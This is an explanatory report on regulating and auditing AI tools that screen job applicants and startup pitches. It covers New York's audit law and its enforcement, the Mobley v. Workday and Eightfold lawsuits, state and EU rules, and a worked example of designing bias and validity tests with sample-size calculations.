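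Groves and colleagues also found little agreement on what an auditor is. Some interviewees advised clients on how to fix problems and saw no conflict with their independence. Others thought an auditor should only assess, and two of them refused the title because they wanted to give advice. Many had audited companies they already had a business relationship with. The rule bars auditors from having a financial interest in the client, but the client still chooses and pays the auditor.

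### The State Comptroller checks the city

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the review called the enforcement "ineffective". Timko and Schmidt give a fuller account in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, but they write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells audits under the law and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

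The city's department had examined 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and identified 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and publication. Nobody has fully investigated them. The department had taken the 32 names from lists of companies with published audits, compiled at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. It was therefore checking employers that had at least tried to comply, and its review could not show how many others should have published an audit but had not.

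The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint process by calling 311, the city's information line, to complain about hiring tools. Most of the calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer named in the complaint. Getting every call to the department would help only a little, because applicants who receive no notice have no reason to suspect that a tool was used.

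The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had limited resources. The lack of evidence is a weak defense because of null compliance, which leaves outsiders little evidence of violations to find. The department is better placed to find violations than the Cornell researchers because it can interview employers, ask for demonstrations and inspect documents. According to the Comptroller, the law already allows it to look for violations without waiting for a complaint.

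The department agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, closer reviews of audits and more help from the city's technology office. But it declined to study why complaints are so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller identified. The changes should therefore help the department handle known cases much more than they help it find new ones.

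There are few public signs of change so far. The department's web page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* has an online complaint form and lists the failures people can report, but in August 2026 it still had a notice that enforcement "will begin" in July 2023. The City Council has ordered a study of how these tools affect employees, through *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026). The study may produce better evidence, but the new law does not change what employers have to publish.

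### Is a weak audit law better than none?

The law's defenders see it as a first attempt that others can improve. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that it was like the first pancake, which is "always pretty awful" but has to come before the others. Another said the audits had led clients to document their systems and discuss how they should use them. Wright and colleagues are critical of the law, but they think its most likely benefit is that employers measure what their tools do and ask whether they need them. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino welcome the law as a step towards standard audits, though their firm, like the auditors in the interviews, earns money from such laws.

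Businesses and civil rights groups have criticised the law for opposite reasons. When the city was drafting the rules, vendors and hiring platforms called them too broad and burdensome, and one platform wanted internal teams to be allowed to do the audits. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) cites the law as an example of growing complexity for employers. Civil society groups argued that the "substantially assist" test would let employers exempt themselves, and the low number of published audits is consistent with that prediction.

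The idea that applicants would use the audits to protect themselves has the least support. The Cornell students often failed to find the documents in half an hour, and none of the reports contained enough explanation to guide a decision. Even with a clear report, an applicant could not tell whether a tool with an impact ratio of 0.75 does better or worse than the employer's human recruiters, because the law does not require figures for the recruiters. For the same reason, it is unclear whether applicants gain when an employer gives up its tool to avoid the audit.

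Critics have suggested several changes to the law. Groves and colleagues want vendors to share the legal duty. Wright and colleagues would also consider a minimum impact ratio, but a fixed minimum could rule out a justified job requirement and would give employers another reason to declare their tools exempt. Their proposal to widen the law's scope looks more promising. The law would then cover any system that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. Gerchick and colleagues would require employers to register an audit with the city before they use a tool. With the wider scope and the register, the city could identify employers that had skipped the audit by comparing the register with vendors' customer lists.

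## Mobley v. Workday: who answers for a biased tool, and why investors face fewer rules

New York City's audit law binds only employers. *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit in federal court in San Francisco, tests whether job applicants can also hold a vendor liable. Workday sells software that employers use to collect and process applications. No court has found that its tools discriminate. The rulings so far concern which claims can go ahead and what evidence the plaintiffs can obtain.

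### When a vendor counts as an employer

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in February 2023. He alleged that since 2017 he had applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform, was qualified for them, and got none. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. His résumé lists a graduation date of 1995, which suggests his age, and a degree from Morehouse, one of the historically Black colleges that Karvonen and Marks used as a racial cue.

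The court dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 because he had not shown how Workday could be an "employment agency" under discrimination law (Law and the Workplace, 2024). He then argued that Workday was an agent of the employers. Judge Rita Lin accepted this theory in July 2024 (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024).

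Federal discrimination statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Other courts had held that an outside firm is an agent when an employer hands it a function that employers traditionally perform. Judge Lin ruled that rejecting applicants and choosing whom to advance are such functions, whether a person or a program performs them. A vendor whose product just carries out the employer's instructions is not an agent. If an employer sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and drops everyone over 40, the company that makes the spreadsheet software is not liable.

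Workday argued that the word "agent" makes employers responsible for their agents but does not make the agents themselves liable. It also cited an appeals court decision that individual supervisors are not liable. Lin replied that employers control their supervisors closely, whereas a vendor may know things about its tool that its customers don't. If a vendor secretly designed a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges, an employer could use it without intending to discriminate. Without agent liability, nobody would then be liable for intentional discrimination.

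On this reasoning, a vendor whose language model rates résumés looks more like an employer's agent than a spreadsheet maker does, because the model determines how much each qualification counts. It is less clear whether the underlying model's provider is also an agent, since employers have not directly delegated any hiring to it.

Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because Mobley had alleged no facts that suggested intent. Intent requires more than knowing that a tool disadvantages a group. The disparate impact claims survived, partly because so many employers in different industries had rejected him.

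That pattern was enough to let the case proceed, but it is weak evidence of bias. The plaintiffs have since cited testimony from a Workday witness that employers received more than 356 million applications through its recruiting software in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had that chance of success, about one in 2,700 people who sent 100 applications would get no offer. The real share must be higher, because some applicants are less competitive. Only a comparison between groups could show whether Workday's tools contribute to the pattern.

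### The age collective and the 2026 rulings

Four more applicants over 40 joined Mobley, and in May 2025 Lin let them invite others to join the age claim as a collective action. Only people who opt in are included, unlike in a class action, which generally includes everyone who fits the definition unless they opt out. *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) covers people aged 40 or over who applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". Applicants meet that last condition if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application, the result was not a recommendation to hire, and either the employer received the result or the tool rejected them automatically.

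The definition did not specify what counts as a recommendation. One feature, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and rates the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Lin suggested that a "low" rating could count as a denial, but left the parties to work out whether "fair" or "good" could too.

Workday said that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period, so a notice could reach hundreds of millions of people. Lin answered that the scale of the alleged discrimination was no reason to leave people uninformed. Workday later tried to exclude applicants scored by HiredScore, a product it acquired in 2024. Lin still ordered Workday to list the customers that had enabled AI features, according to HR Dive.

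The age claim also depends on whether the federal age discrimination act lets job applicants, as well as employees, sue over disparate impact, which is unsettled. Two federal appeals courts have held that it does not. HR Dive (2026) reports that Workday argued that Congress had tried and failed to add applicants to the act. In March 2026 Lin rejected this argument. She was persuaded by the longstanding contrary view of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. In July she refused to let Workday appeal the point immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. A higher court could still overturn her ruling and end the age claim, regardless of the evidence about the tools.

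Another ruling, on 22 June 2026, extended the case to California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that the plaintiffs alleged Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Lin held that this allegation was enough to apply the state's employment discrimination law, even to applicants who live elsewhere. She also held that Workday would be liable for its own conduct under that law, so the plaintiffs don't first have to prove that a particular employer broke it.

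Lin allowed a claim by a cancer survivor with asthma who alleges that the tools treat medical leave and patterns of treatment and recovery as signs of poor health. Lin dismissed a new claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it, so the dismissal is not evidence of how the tools treat those applicants. Workday told HR Dive that the claims are false, that its tools evaluate only job qualifications and that its customers control their own hiring.

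### Bias tests the plaintiffs cannot see

Workday says it tests its products for bias, but the plaintiffs have not obtained the results. In May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that attorney-client privilege protects the data from those tests. According to *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, Workday had stated that its lawyers selected the data, that the purpose was legal advice and that it had not given the data to any regulator. Beeler also held that Workday did not waive the privilege by mentioning the testing in a published fact sheet. A test like this cannot serve as a formal bias audit, because outsiders cannot examine its method or result.

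Beeler also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data. Workday's contracts let it disclose the data under a court order, but she held that this did not give Workday the legal control that would require it to produce the data. Some employers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for it. The plaintiffs won access to reports on the makeup of Workday's own workforce, because Workday uses the same tools to hire. These reports could show what Workday knew about possible disparities, but they cannot replace selection rates at the employers that rejected the plaintiffs.

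### Workday asks to split up the case

On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify a class action, according to *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), a Columbus' BIN 1230 article that draws on a Reuters report. On 10 November Workday opposed the request and asked her to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. If she does, its members would have to pursue their claims individually. Lin plans to hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

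In filings summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the people who joined the case. It says two companies built the three disputed features, and each customer decides whether to turn them on and how to configure them. The plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from both the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not.

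Most applications fail at every employer, so similar stories of rejection from different employers reveal little about whether older applicants fare worse than younger ones. A useful test would compare the gap in success rates between the two groups at employers that turned a feature on and at similar employers that did not, or at one employer before and after it enabled the feature. Workday says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data they obtained do not include it. In 2025 Lin had suggested estimating applicants' ages from their graduation years when identifying whom to notify. The same method might supply some of the missing ages, though with some errors.

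Workday also argues that the court would have to examine each job separately. The pymetrics records support this statistically, because pooled rates hid gaps in individual positions. Lin held in 2025 that differences between employers don't prevent a collective case if a shared system causes a net disparity. Pooled evidence suits such a case, but it could hurt the plaintiffs by hiding disparities in particular jobs. If each applicant had to sue alone, however, few could afford the experts and data needed to prove a disparity.

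### Is an applicant's score a consumer report?

A second California case could give applicants access to their scores without requiring them to prove bias. In January 2026 Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold, the vendor whose Match Score did well in the company's own comparison with language models. They rely on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 law best known for regulating credit reports. The law also covers reports on people's character, reputation or way of life that a company compiles and sells to employers for hiring decisions.

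A lawsuit alleges that Eightfold collects data from social media and other online sources and sells rankings of candidates (Bloomberg Government, *Eightfold AI Sued Over 'Hidden' Reports on Job Applicants*, 2026). If those rankings are consumer reports, an employer must give applicants a copy before using it to reject them, and notify them again after the decision (Fisher Phillips, *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations*, 2026). Applicants could then dispute errors, such as a job the software missed.

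The case moved to federal court, and in April 2026 Eightfold asked the judge to dismiss it. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), Eightfold argues that it only makes software that employers use to analyse information applicants have supplied. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether Eightfold adds data from elsewhere, as the plaintiffs allege. If the plaintiffs win, applicants would learn that a tool had scored them, which they often can't find out under New York City's law. That could help them find errors, but it would not amount to a bias audit because they would not learn how the tool scored other groups.

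### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The EEOC supported Mobley's agent theory in 2024. Since then, the federal government has turned against disparate impact claims, the kind on which his case rests. Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed on 23 April 2025, directs federal agencies to stop enforcing civil rights laws on that basis as far as the law allows. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that the EEOC also deleted its guidance on assessing adverse impact from hiring software. In September 2025 the agency decided to close its remaining charges based only on disparate impact, and in December the Justice Department repealed its disparate impact rules for organisations that receive federal money.

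The order's stated rationale is that disparate impact liability pushes employers to hire by race to avoid lawsuits, because it treats unequal results as a sign of discrimination. The risk is real for a firm that would rather adjust its numbers than pay to prove a test is job-related. But the Civil Rights Act of 1991 already bars employers from changing test scores or using different cut-offs because of race or sex. In the invented example at the start, the employer could not lawfully fix the impact ratio by advancing 300 more people for belonging to group B, but it could drop an irrelevant criterion, such as a career gap, for everyone.

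Supporters of disparate impact law answer that intent is often impossible to prove. Software adds to the difficulty because a tool can learn a harmful pattern that nobody chose. Mobley's intent claims failed before he had seen any of Workday's records. The law also does not demand equal results, since it allows a job-relatedness defence. The 1991 act gives supporters the stronger legal position because a president can't repeal a statute by executive order.

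Private lawsuits such as Mobley's can therefore continue, but investigating bias becomes harder in practice. The EEOC can demand an employer's records before anyone sues, while private plaintiffs must first survive a motion to dismiss and may then face the same obstacles as Mobley.

### State laws and the EU's AI Act

Some states have moved in the opposite direction. The table shows how four of them regulated hiring tools in December 2026.

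| State | Main rule | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California | Existing discrimination law covers automated tools, and employers must keep the tools' data for four years | In force since October 2025 |
| Illinois | Employers may not use AI that has a discriminatory effect, or use zip codes as a proxy, and must give notice that they use AI | In force since January 2026, but the state has postponed detailed notice rules |
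| Connecticut | Using an automated tool is no defence to a discrimination claim | In force since October 2026, with notice duties from October 2027 |
| Colorado | A 2024 act would have required reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI | Replaced in May 2026 by a new act, SB 26-189 |

The Connecticut dates combine two accounts. Washington Legal Foundation gives October 2027 for the notice duties, while Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that the rule on defences took effect a year earlier. Colorado postponed its 2024 act before replacing it, so older guides to that act are out of date. Another executive order, issued in December 2025, directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and criticised Colorado's.

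California, Illinois and Connecticut do not require a bias audit, but in California and Connecticut a court or agency can consider evidence of anti-bias testing when it evaluates a discrimination claim. To use that evidence, a company would have to disclose its tests, and it generally cannot rely on the results in court while withholding the details as privileged.

The European Union's AI Act goes further for hiring. Makers of high-risk recruitment tools will have to examine training data for bias, document the system and allow for human oversight, and employers will have to tell candidates that they use such a tool. These duties apply from 2 December 2027. Many older papers give August 2026, which was the date until an amendment took effect in July 2026. Even under these duties, makers can generally check their own compliance without an outside auditor.

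### What binds a fund that ranks startups

Most of these laws protect people in a particular relationship, such as a worker with an employer or a borrower with a lender. A founder who offers shares to a fund usually has neither relationship with it. US employment law covers the fund's own recruitment, but a pitch is not a job application, even if the founder will later draw a salary from the startup. Mobley's agent theory would not change this, because the vendor would be acting for a fund that owes the founder no duty as an employer. The argument in Kistler's case also would not apply to a tool that a fund builds only for itself, since the fund sells no reports to others.

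Fair-lending law comes closer to covering investors. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other traits, including when they lend to businesses. Lenders must also give rejected applicants their reasons, though businesses often have to ask for them. The act applies to credit, meaning a right to defer payment of a debt. Buying shares creates no debt, since the startup owes the fund nothing if the business fails. The act does cover funds that make ordinary loans to startups, but convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares, are harder to classify. Even for loans, protection against disparate impact may be weaker, because the federal consumer finance regulator proposed in November 2025 to stop recognising such claims under the act.

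Section 1981, which dates from the Civil Rights Act of 1866, is the federal law that most clearly applies to investment. It bans race discrimination in making contracts, and an investment is a contract, so a fund that deliberately marked down Black founders would break this law. But Section 1981 does not cover sex or age, and a plaintiff must prove both intent and that the outcome would have been different without the discrimination. Mobley's claim under it failed because he had not alleged intent. A paired test could help a founder prove that discrimination changed the outcome, by showing that a racial cue alone changed the tool's decision. It would not prove that the fund intended to discriminate, and it is unclear how a court would treat a fund that saw such a result and kept using the tool.

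Section 1981 also limits how a fund can correct a bias. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked a grant contest run by the Fearless Fund, a venture firm in Atlanta, because only businesses owned by Black women could enter. A fund that offset its tool's bias by adding points for founders of one race would risk a similar claim, so it is safer to remove the feature that causes the bias.

State law may partly fill the gap on sex. California bars businesses from refusing to contract with people in the state because of traits including sex and race. That wording could cover a refusal to invest, but a founder would generally have to prove intent here too.

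The EU AI Act's high-risk category for credit scoring covers tools that assess the creditworthiness of individuals. A tool that ranks companies for equity investment falls outside it, even if founders' careers affect the ranking. The uses listed in the employment category concern recruiting and managing workers, although its heading mentions "access to self-employment", which a founder might cite. A fund in the EU could therefore have to meet the high-risk duties for the tool that screens its job applicants but not for the one that screens its startups.

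California's SB 54, a 2023 law aimed specifically at venture funds, requires funds with certain links to the state to report each year, from 2026, on the gender, race and other traits of the founders they backed. Founders can decline to answer, and funds report only totals. The law does not require an audit of how funds chose those founders, or any data on the founders they rejected.

Readers cannot calculate an impact ratio from the reports, because the reports leave out rejected founders. Suppose a fund reports that women founded 4 of the 20 companies it backed. It would publish the same report whether 40 women and 160 men had pitched or 100 of each. In the first case, the fund selected 10% of each group, and the impact ratio is 1. In the second, it selected 4% of the women and 16% of the men, and the ratio is 0.25.

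## Designing and reporting an audit: a worked example for an employer and a fund

A fund can calculate an impact ratio from its own records, although outsiders cannot calculate one from California's founder reports. The employer and fund in this example are invented. The employer receives 20,000 applications a year, and a language model scores each résumé from 0 to 100. Recruiters read the 4,000 résumés with the highest scores (20%), and the employer hires 400 people (2%). The fund receives 2,000 pitches a year, 300 of them from startups led by women. Its tool passes the top half to an analyst. The fund then meets 400 founders (20%) and invests in 40 companies (2%).

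### Fixing what is under test

The plan starts with the decision that could do the most harm. For both the employer and the fund, this is the tool's first cut, because no one reads the applications it rejects and a mistake is likely to go unnoticed. Both need to know how often the tool advances each group and whether it rejects good applicants more often in one group than in another. If the fund's tool also suggested how much to invest, that decision would need its own test.

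Next, the deployer freezes the system by choosing a fixed model version, where the provider offers one, and keeping the version records and prompt, as Facchini recommends. A hash of the prompt, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character, makes later edits easy to detect. The employer's frozen prompt has to include its company description, and the fund has to save the web pages its tool retrieved. If the provider later changes the model, readers can use these records to tell which system the results describe.

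The employer and the fund should check their historical records before relying on them in any test. The employer should find out whether "successful" meant an interview, an offer or a good performance review, and who decided. If the prompt contains past decisions, the employer can run the tool with and without them. A gap between groups that appears only when the past decisions are included probably comes from those decisions. The fund's records from its five most recent years cover about 200 investments and include no outcomes for the founders it turned down, so they are better evidence of its past preferences than of who deserved funding.

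### Finding out who belongs to which group

An outcome audit needs demographic records, unlike a paired test, in which the auditor chooses the name or other signal. The most accurate source is usually the applicants themselves, so the employer can ask for race, sex, age and disability on a voluntary form that recruiters never see. Suppose 12,000 of the 20,000 applicants answer the question about race, of whom 7,200 are white and 1,800 are Black. The other 8,000 may differ from those who answered, since people who expect discrimination have a reason to leave the question blank. The employer should at least compare the tool's selection rates for people who answered and people who did not.

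The fund needs its own form for everyone who pitches, because the data for its California report cover only founders it backed. It also has to decide in advance how to classify teams. "Led by a woman" could mean that the chief executive is a woman or that at least one founder is, and the choice could change the result.

Auditors can estimate missing demographic data without asking anyone. A common US method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, estimates race from a person's surname and where they live. Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white. If an applicant's neighbourhood contains four times as large a share of the country's Black population as of its white population, the estimated probability that the applicant is Black rises from 50% to 80%. Auditors can estimate gender from first names in a similar way, but some names, such as Andrea, are men's names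 in some countries and women's in others. Disability cannot be estimated from names. Surname geocoding works poorly for the fund, because a startup's office address reveals little about where its founders live.

Random errors in these guesses tend to make a disparity look smaller. Suppose a tool advances 20% of one group and 16% of another, the groups are equally large, and the method classifies 80% of each correctly. The measured rates would be 19.2% and 16.8%, giving an impact ratio of 0.88 instead of 0.80. Non-random errors can exaggerate a disparity. If the method mostly recognises Black applicants who live in segregated neighbourhoods, and the tool marks down people from those neighbourhoods, the measured gap will be larger than the gap for Black applicants as a whole.

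Both approaches carry privacy risks. A self-report form creates a file of sensitive facts that could leak or reach a recruiter, so the employer should store it separately and let only the auditor link it to the scores. Estimation attaches a racial label to people who never agreed to it and cannot correct it. European data protection law gives special protection to data about ethnicity and health, and this can include estimates. In New York, the employer could use estimates for its own analysis but not for the audit the city requires.

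### How many people an outcome audit needs

A small outcome audit can easily miss a serious gap. The usual calculation asks how many people each group must contain for the audit to detect a gap of a given size 80% of the time (its power), while raising a false alarm only 5% of the time when no gap exists. With equal groups and selection rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number per group is about

7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

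The 7.85 is roughly (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. For rates of 20% and 16%, an impact ratio of 0.8, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.2944 / 0.0016, or about 1,450 people per group. Rates of 2% and 1.6% have the same ratio but require about 17,300 people per group, because the difference between the rates is ten times smaller and the formula divides by its square.

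The table applies the calculation to the fund. The last two columns account for the fund's unequal group sizes, since having 1,700 pitches from men partly makes up for having only 300 from women.

| Fund's decision | Rates compared | Needed per group, if equal | Women's pitches needed | Years to collect them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool passes the pitch to an analyst | 50% and 40% | 385 | 220 | 0.7 |
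| Fund meets the founder | 20% and 16% | 1,450 | 800 | 2.7 |
| Fund invests | 2% and 1.6% | 17,300 | 9,400 | 31 |

The fund would need three decades to audit its investments this way, and it would have replaced the tool many times by then. It can audit the first cut within a year and meetings within three years. After one year, it could reliably detect a disparity in meetings only if the ratio were about 0.69 or lower.

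The employer has enough data to audit its first cut. With four white applicants for every Black one, it needs about 860 Black applicants to detect a ratio of 0.8, and it has 1,800. But it would need more than five years of data to audit its hires. It also needs to analyze each job separately, because pooled rates can hide gaps. For a job with 270 known Black applicants and 1,080 white ones, the audit could reliably detect only a ratio of about 0.66 or lower. Gaebler and colleagues turned to paired tests because they had the same difficulty with their 801 applicants, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How to Detect Bias in Large Language Models*.

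### Changing one signal at a time

Paired tests need fewer cases because each file serves as its own control, so differences in quality between pitches don't add noise. The number of pairs required is about

7.85 × share of pairs with different answers / gap²

GPT-3.5-turbo gave different answers in about 6% of pairs. At that rate, detecting a gap of 2 percentage points takes about 1,200 pairs, and detecting 1 point takes 4,700. A test of 1,200 pairs would detect the larger gaps reported in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* and usually miss the smaller ones.

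The fund can turn last year's 2,000 pitches into 2,000 pairs, enough to reliably detect a gap as small as about 1.5 points in the tool's first cut. An outcome audit of the same pitches would reliably detect only gaps of about 9 points or more. The fund therefore has to rely mainly on paired tests, although they cannot measure the effect of differences between the pitches that men and women actually submit. It should first run a pilot to see how often the two versions of a pitch get different answers. If 20% of pairs did, the smallest gap it could reliably detect would rise to 2.8 points. Both deployers should also spread the pairs over dozens of names, so that one unusual name cannot determine the result.

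Varying only the names is not enough, since other cues for the same group can produce different results. A test limited to race and sex can also miss the group that a model treats worst. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) tested 29 models on profiles for 177 occupations. Among otherwise identical candidates, the post-trained models selected women 13% more often than men, Black candidates 8% more often than white candidates, and disabled candidates 6% less often than candidates without a disability.

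Wang and colleagues also compared ten models before and after post-training, a direct test that Gao and colleagues' hypothesis had lacked. Post-training made the advantages for women and Black candidates about five times as large and more than doubled the penalty for disability. This supports the idea that post-training overcorrects, but the models slightly favoured Black candidates even before post-training, so it does not support the idea that they start out favouring white candidates. The profiles stated each trait explicitly, so subtler cues might have less effect.

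Post-trained models imposed an extra penalty on women, Black candidates and disabled candidates when their profiles lacked work experience, so the employer should include sparse résumés among its pairs. It should also include unqualified candidates, because a test using only qualified ones could miss a tool that wrongly promotes unqualified members of a favoured group (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026, *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*).

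The audit plan by Yashwant and colleagues at the staffing firm ManpowerGroup is among the most detailed available, but two parts of it need changing. The first is the ranking, which compares each altered résumé only with others that have the same alteration. If a tool took 20 points from every woman, the order among the women would stay the same, and every measure based on rank would show no bias. Only the comparison of raw scores would reveal the penalty. The employer should instead rank each altered résumé against competitors' unaltered résumés.

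The other problem is their check that altering a résumé has not changed the qualifications in it. They measure the change with the same similarity score they are testing for bias, so bias in the score would look like a change in qualifications. Having a person compare the two lists of qualifications would avoid this circularity.

### Testing the score and the people who use it

Both deployers can test validity without data on past outcomes by building pairs in which one candidate is clearly better, as Castleman did. The employer can base the pairs on its own job advertisements. It should use more than one model to write the résumés, because the choice of model can affect the result. GPT-4o-mini chose the better candidate in 90% of one set of pairs when Gemini had written the résumés, but in only 74% when Claude had. People should also check a sample of the pairs for errors. Castleman manually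 reviewed 80 pairs and removed four for this reason.

The same pairs can test whether the tool makes more mistakes against one gender if the better candidate is a woman in half of them and a man in the other half. Suppose the tool chooses the better candidate 94% of the time when he is a man and 84% when she is a woman. Its average of 89% might look acceptable, but the tool would reject the better candidate more than twice as often when she is a woman.

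The fund can similarly make two versions of an old pitch, for example one with paying customers and one with only expressions of interest. This tests whether the tool responds sensibly to evidence, but not whether it can predict returns. To learn what the tool misses, an analyst can read a random sample of the pitches the tool rejected.

A hiring process can be unfair even when the screening tool is fair. Suppose the employer's tool advances 20% of men and 20% of women, but recruiters then interview 50% of the men it advances and 40% of the women. Overall, 10% of male applicants and 8% of female applicants get interviews, an impact ratio of 0.8 that comes entirely from the recruiters' decisions. The employer should also count how often recruiters overrule the tool's score in each group.

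These counts don't show what recruiters would have done without the tool. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) suggests a way to compare recruiters with a language model. The researchers, who work for Malt, a marketplace for freelancers, varied the features of freelancers' profiles in every combination to estimate how much each feature influenced a model. They then describe how to repeat the experiment with recruiters. The employer could also show the tool's score to a random half of the recruiters. If those who see the score treat women differently from how the other recruiters do, the score has changed their judgement. The fund may have only three or four analysts, so even a large number of test pitches would show more about those analysts' habits than about the tool's general effect on people.

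### Setting the criteria before seeing the results

Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor presumes one answer until the evidence against it is strong enough. The presumption determines who bears the burden of proof. Suppose the employer's tool advances 324 of 1,800 Black applicants (18%) and 1,440 of 7,200 white applicants (20%). Suppose also that the fund takes meetings on 54 of 300 pitches from women (18%) and 340 of 1,700 from men (20%). Both impact ratios are 0.90, but the 95% confidence interval is 0.81 to 1.00 for the employer and 0.69 to 1.17 for the fund.

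If the auditor presumes that a process is fair, both deployers pass, because neither gap is statistically significant. If the auditor presumes a ratio below 0.8 until the evidence rules that out, the employer passes and the fund fails. A fund this small would often pass a lenient audit of meetings and fail a strict one even with the same process, so the plan needs a third verdict, "inconclusive". The measured ratio alone is also unreliable, because if the true ratio were exactly 0.8, about half of all audits would measure a lower one by chance.

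The deployers could write down these criteria and date them before the first test:

| Test | Employer passes if | Fund passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Paired test of the first cut | The 95% interval for the gap stays within 2 points either way, with 5,000 pairs | The same, with 2,000 pairs |
| Outcome audit of the first cut | The 95% interval for the impact ratio is above 0.8 | The same |
| Validity | The tool prefers the better candidate in at least 90% of pairs, and the rate differs between groups by less than 5 points | The same, with stronger and weaker versions of a pitch |
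| Human stage | The 95% interval for the ratio of interview rates is above 0.8 | No verdict, but the fund reports meeting rates and their interval |

The 0.8 limit comes from the four-fifths rule, but the other limits are policy choices and should be justified in the report. The plan should also include a correction for the number of tests, such as Benjamini–Hochberg.

Yashwant and colleagues warn against "threshold-shopping", or adjusting the limits until the results look good. They require developers to declare the limits first and to keep one fixed configuration. But they also combine the verdicts into a single risk score, which counts a failure as three times as serious as a borderline result. Under their formula, a tool could fail 13 of 90 tests, pass the rest and still be "low risk". If all 13 failures concerned disabled applicants, the score would not show this, so an audit report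 should list each verdict separately.

### After a failed test

If swapping a name changes the decision, the prompt or the model is probably the cause. If the paired tests pass but the outcome audit fails, the employer should look at the cut-off, proxies such as career gaps, and differences in qualifications between applicant groups.

Changing the cut-off for everyone is the simplest remedy. The employer could have recruiters read the top 30% of résumés instead of the top 20%, which would add 2,000 résumés a year to their reading. This helps if many applicants from the disadvantaged group score just below the old cut-off, but it doesn't correct the scores.

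Removing a feature is more direct, provided the tool remains valid. Suppose the current tool has an impact ratio of 0.72 and ranks the better candidate higher in 94% of 1,000 validity pairs. When career gaps are removed as a feature, the figures become 0.84 and 93%. The one-point loss in validity is within the range of chance, so the employer has little reason to keep the old version. If the feature measures something the job needs, the employer should document the evidence and still search for an equally valid criterion with less disparity. An employer that tries 20 versions will probably find one that looks good by chance, so it should run a final test of the chosen version on files not used in the search.

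Adding an instruction to avoid bias to the prompt takes almost no effort, and it worked well in one study of lending. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, Bowen, Price and colleagues changed applicants' race and credit scores in real loan applications and found that language models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants. Telling the models to make unbiased decisions eliminated the gap in approvals and significantly reduced the gap in interest rates, according to the abstract reproduced by Public Citizen.

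The hiring evidence is less encouraging. Gerszberg and colleagues told seven older models to uphold diversity, equity and inclusion, and separately asked them to explain their answers. Neither change consistently produced less gender bias than the plain prompt. With one of these prompts, a Llama model was up to three times as likely to hire women as men. Asking for reasons also made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone. The study's bias measure relies on *p*-values, which depend on sample size as well as the size of the gap, so it is a poor guide to how much each prompt helped. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) also tested asking for reasons. Average disparity rose slightly, from about 0.064 to 0.072, but some models improved, and there was no significant overall pattern.

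An instruction can also make bias worse. In *Generative AI and Price Discrimination in the Housing Market*, which Facchini cites, telling a model to ignore content related to discrimination widened a racial gap. The paper is about house prices, and it found overall that generative AI can reduce price discrimination. The widened gap is a reason to test an instruction before relying on it, but it isn't evidence that instructions usually increase bias in hiring.

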